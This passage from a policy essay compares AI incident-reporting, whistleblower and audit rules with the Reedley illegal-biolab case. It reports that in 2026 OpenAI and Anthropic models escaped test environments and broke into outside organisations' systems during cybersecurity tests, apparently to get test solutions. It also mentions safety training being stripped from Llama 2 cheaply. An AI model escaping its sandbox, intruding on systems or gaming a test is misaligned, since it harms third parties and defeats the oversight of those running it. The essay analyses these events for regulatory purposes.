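How dangerous the warehouse was remains disputed. In May 2026 a jury convicted its operator, Jia Bei Zhu, on 12 counts. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California wrote in *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* that the FDA, CDC and FBI had traced the mice and pathogens to a failed attempt to make COVID-19 tests at the company's earlier site in Fresno, and that neither the mice nor the pathogens posed a risk to humans. The committee found no sign of active test manufacturing in Reedley and considered the risk unknowable. The agencies' explanation is plausible,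 but it is hard to be as confident as they are about vials that nobody tested.

All 12 convictions were for fraud, distributing misbranded tests or lying to the FDA. The city manager told ABC30 that none related to the biological material (*Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed*, 2026). KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) gives the latest sentencing date as 14 December 2026.

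Police searched a second site, a house in Las Vegas, on 31 January 2026 after a tip (Newsday, 2026). Howell reports that several visitors to the house had said they became "deathly ill". Investigators recovered 1,266 samples. *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (SNCTC, 2026), a summary by a southern Nevada counter-terrorism centre, reports that a laboratory had tested 15 of them, which involved influenza A and B, and that more tests would follow. The FBI said many of the materials had degraded too much to identify with certainty.

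Howell writes that Zhu apparently kept a laboratory running in Las Vegas while in federal custody. The centre's summary describes only an attempt to open a laboratory with items from California that ended up in the house in late 2023. It lists the lack of clear authority to regulate or investigate among the main lessons.

Officials found the first site after noticing a hose and the second after receiving a tip. Bills introduced after Reedley would require regular evaluations of high-containment laboratories and train local officials to recognise illegal ones. Requiring suppliers to check and record who buys pathogens would probably catch more illegal laboratories, since even a secret one usually has to buy its materials.

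### Which AI developers do the laws miss?

AI laws have similar gaps, but most of them come from size and purpose rather than from who pays.

| Developer or model | California now, New York and Illinois from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with revenue below $500 million | Must report incidents if its model passes 10^26 operations, but owes no safety framework or summaries of internal risks | Covered if its model passes 10^25 operations |
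| Model below the computation threshold | Not covered | Covered only if the Commission designates it |
| Foreign developer | Covered in principle, though a state may struggle to collect a fine | Covered if it offers the model in the EU |
| Open-weight model | Covered, but nobody can recall the copies | Covered above the threshold, with the same problem |
| Copy modified by someone else | The modifier is covered only if it uses enough computation itself | The modifier takes on duties if it uses more than a third of the original computation |
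| Specialised biological model | Generally not covered | Generally not covered |
| Model used only inside a company | Incident reports, and summaries of internal risks from large developers | Mostly outside the Act unless the company plans to market it |

The computation thresholds leave out some very capable models. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, did about as well on many tests as leading American models of the time. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per token for each parameter used, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American states'.

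This gap matters less for the first warning than for later ones. The largest developers usually reach a new capability first, so a government that hears from them will know the capability exists. A smaller company may then reproduce it with weaker safeguards, and no state law would require the company to tell anyone.

Modified copies are even harder to regulate. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models for less than $200. Someone who did the same to a more dangerous model would use far less than a third of the computation used to train it, and the developer would have no way of knowing. This is another reason for developers of open-weight models to send any notice before release.

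Specialised biological models may be the most serious omission, because notices from large developers of general-purpose models would not reveal what these models can do. Evo 2, a DNA model that the nonprofit Arc Institute released openly in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The same formula puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is 22 times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order but below every threshold in force now. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, but no law required them to.

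The July 2026 policy on biological research does little about this. It generally permits purely computational work, even designing a new organism with software. It applies once a federally funded researcher plans to make the organism. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor research that combines AI and biology.

The reporting gap for models used only inside a company is mainly in Europe. In the United States, the states' quarterly summaries already cover some of the risks of internal use, but they go to state officials. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would also show the federal government how companies use AI to develop new models.

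From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Lowering the computation threshold would extend the law to more companies that pose little risk, so the state would do better to add a separate category for biological models, based on the data they were trained on and what they can design.

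### What does a breach cost?

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Attorney General | Civil fines | 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

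California's fine applies only to large developers. A smaller company whose model passes the computation threshold must report incidents, but the law's penalty section sets no fine if it fails to do so.

European fines can be much larger than American ones. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum of 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. In the earlier example, where a notice leads to a $150 million delay, a $600 million fine would make reporting cheaper than not reporting if the chance of discovery were above 25%. That assumes the Commission would impose the maximum, which it might never do for a late notice.

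Regulators have very little experience enforcing these laws. New York and Illinois cannot yet fine anyone under theirs, and the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only four months ago. About six weeks after California's law took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking it.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's published framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

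Only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53, so a private group can publicise a suspected breach but cannot take it to court. The dispute also depended on what OpenAI had meant by its own policy. A company that writes vaguely will often have this defence, and the state can remove it only by setting some of the terms itself. Developers would learn much more about how strictly they have to read their own frameworks from one decided case, even if the fine were small.

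### The break-ins of 2026

From July to September 2026, AI companies and a government tester disclosed that models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. These events show whether the reporting laws cover a serious failure that injures nobody.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to get the solutions to the test, according to Willison (2026).

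OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were involved in the incidents.

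In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR, Anthropic (2026) found a set of runs that the search had missed, including a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Break-in | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July | 21 July |
| Claude models at three organisations | The earliest in April | 30 July |
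| Claude Mythos 5 in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute | July | 4 August |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | September |

Public disclosure took at most three weeks in OpenAI's case, at least three months for Anthropic's April incident, and more than seven months for the January one.

Britain's institute learned of the third case directly because it was running the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas the access in Anthropic's own tests was accidental. The public learned of the other cases from the companies. American officials may have heard earlier, but outsiders cannot check this in California's records because the state keeps incident reports confidential.

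SB 53 probably did not require a report of any of these events. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's case, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called this a mistake. None of the companies reported a death or an injury, and nothing suggests damage approaching $1 billion. The remaining provision covers deception, but breaking out through a software flaw is not clearly a deceptive technique, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. New York and Illinois use nearly the same list of incidents, so their laws probably would not have covered these events either.

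Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, might have covered these break-ins. It would have required developers to file a report within 72 hours if a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. Companies could still have disputed whether the break-ins increased that risk.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the Hugging Face break-in. A stricter law would bind OpenAI's competitors too, which may be part of why OpenAI wants one. Still, the legislature has little reason to leave the law unchanged when both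 its author and a company it regulates want it to cover more.

European rules were more likely to apply, because Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The companies could dispute whether these breaches were serious enough, and any report would have gone confidentially to the AI Office.

Anthropic did not know what its models had done, so a shorter deadline would not have helped. Deadlines of five days, 72 hours or 15 days all begin when a developer learns of an incident or has reason to suspect one. To find the April break-in sooner, Anthropic would have had to monitor its tests as they ran or check the transcripts soon afterwards. A law could require this for any test of a model's ability to attack computer systems.

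The case also shows a drawback of confidential reporting. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published what happened. If OpenAI had sent a report only to California, SB 53 would not have allowed the state to forward it to Anthropic, and the April break-in might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Would employees speak up?

The people who run a company's tests can see a dangerous result long before officials do. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is protected and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

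The final version protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer on another team who discovers a problem, or someone at an outside firm like the testing partner in Anthropic's break-ins. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but crossing a capability threshold is not a violation. An employee could therefore have the least protection when reporting the information a threshold notice is meant to contain.

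European protection for whistleblowers is broader. In November 2025, the Commission opened a confidential channel for reports about the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's general rules against retaliation have covered people, including contractors, who report breaches of the Act.

Protecting employees who report may not be enough to get them to speak up. At Zhu's trial, several employees testified that they had known it was wrong to mislead customers about the tests but did not want to lose their jobs and feared he would hurt them. AI researchers have different reasons to stay quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public.

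Financial rewards can lead more employees to report wrongdoing. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

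A reward based on California's fines would be too small to have this effect. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the larger penalties it collects. At that rate, a $1 million fine would yield at most $300,000, which is less than many researchers at frontier companies could lose in salary and shares. Rewards also attract weak claims that someone has to investigate. A regulator that received confidential test results from a whistleblower would have to protect them as carefully as if the company had sent them.

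### Auditors and inspectors

Preparing for an outside audit can expose a problem before the auditor reads anything. Anthropic found its January break-in while preparing transcripts for METR, after an earlier internal search had missed it. A company that knows an outsider will see its records has a reason to check them first.

The accuracy of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that measured their pollution. Researchers randomly assigned some factories to a system in which a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers chose them at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. If developers choose and pay their own auditors when Illinois's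 audit requirement begins, the state should at least repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

Under the July 2026 policy on biological research, an independent review body may randomly audit up to a quarter of the cases each year in which researchers declare that their work is not dangerous. At that maximum rate, a researcher who made one false declaration a year for four years would have about a 68% chance of being audited at least once (1 − 0.75^4). For AI, officials could randomly select from the models that companies judge to be below a threshold and have someone other than the company test them. A quarter of the 20 frontier models a year in the earlier example would be only five. The tests would also produce an estimate of how often these judgments are wrong, and biosecurity still has no such estimate for researchers' declarations.

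A government could also station inspectors inside companies permanently, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at every operating nuclear power plant. These inspectors see problems that a visitor might miss, but not all of them. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had been growing for years while inspectors worked at the site, and the plant's operator later paid $28 million over false statements to the regulator.

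An inspector at an AI company could read test results on the day they arrived and attend the meeting where the company decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Placing three inspectors at each of 12 companies would cost $10.8 million a year, assuming $300,000 per inspector. This is a tiny fraction of what the companies spend, but slightly more than Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Recruiting 36 people who understand the work and don't want a job at the company they inspect would be harder than funding them. Inspectors would also learn some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so a regulator would need strict rules on whom they could tell and where they could work next.

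### Government testing

Government testers can discover a capability that a company has missed or played down, without waiting for an employee or auditor to report it. But they need access to the model, which only the European Commission can demand. They also cannot test a model they do not know about, so testing works best alongside a duty to notify the government of large training runs.

Testing can itself be dangerous, as the July incident with Mythos 5 showed. Britain's institute reported what had happened, as a company should. An official who demands access to a dangerous model takes on some of the developer's duties, so a law that gives a government the right to test should also require its testers to secure their systems, record what the model does and report their own incidents on the same deadline as everyone else.
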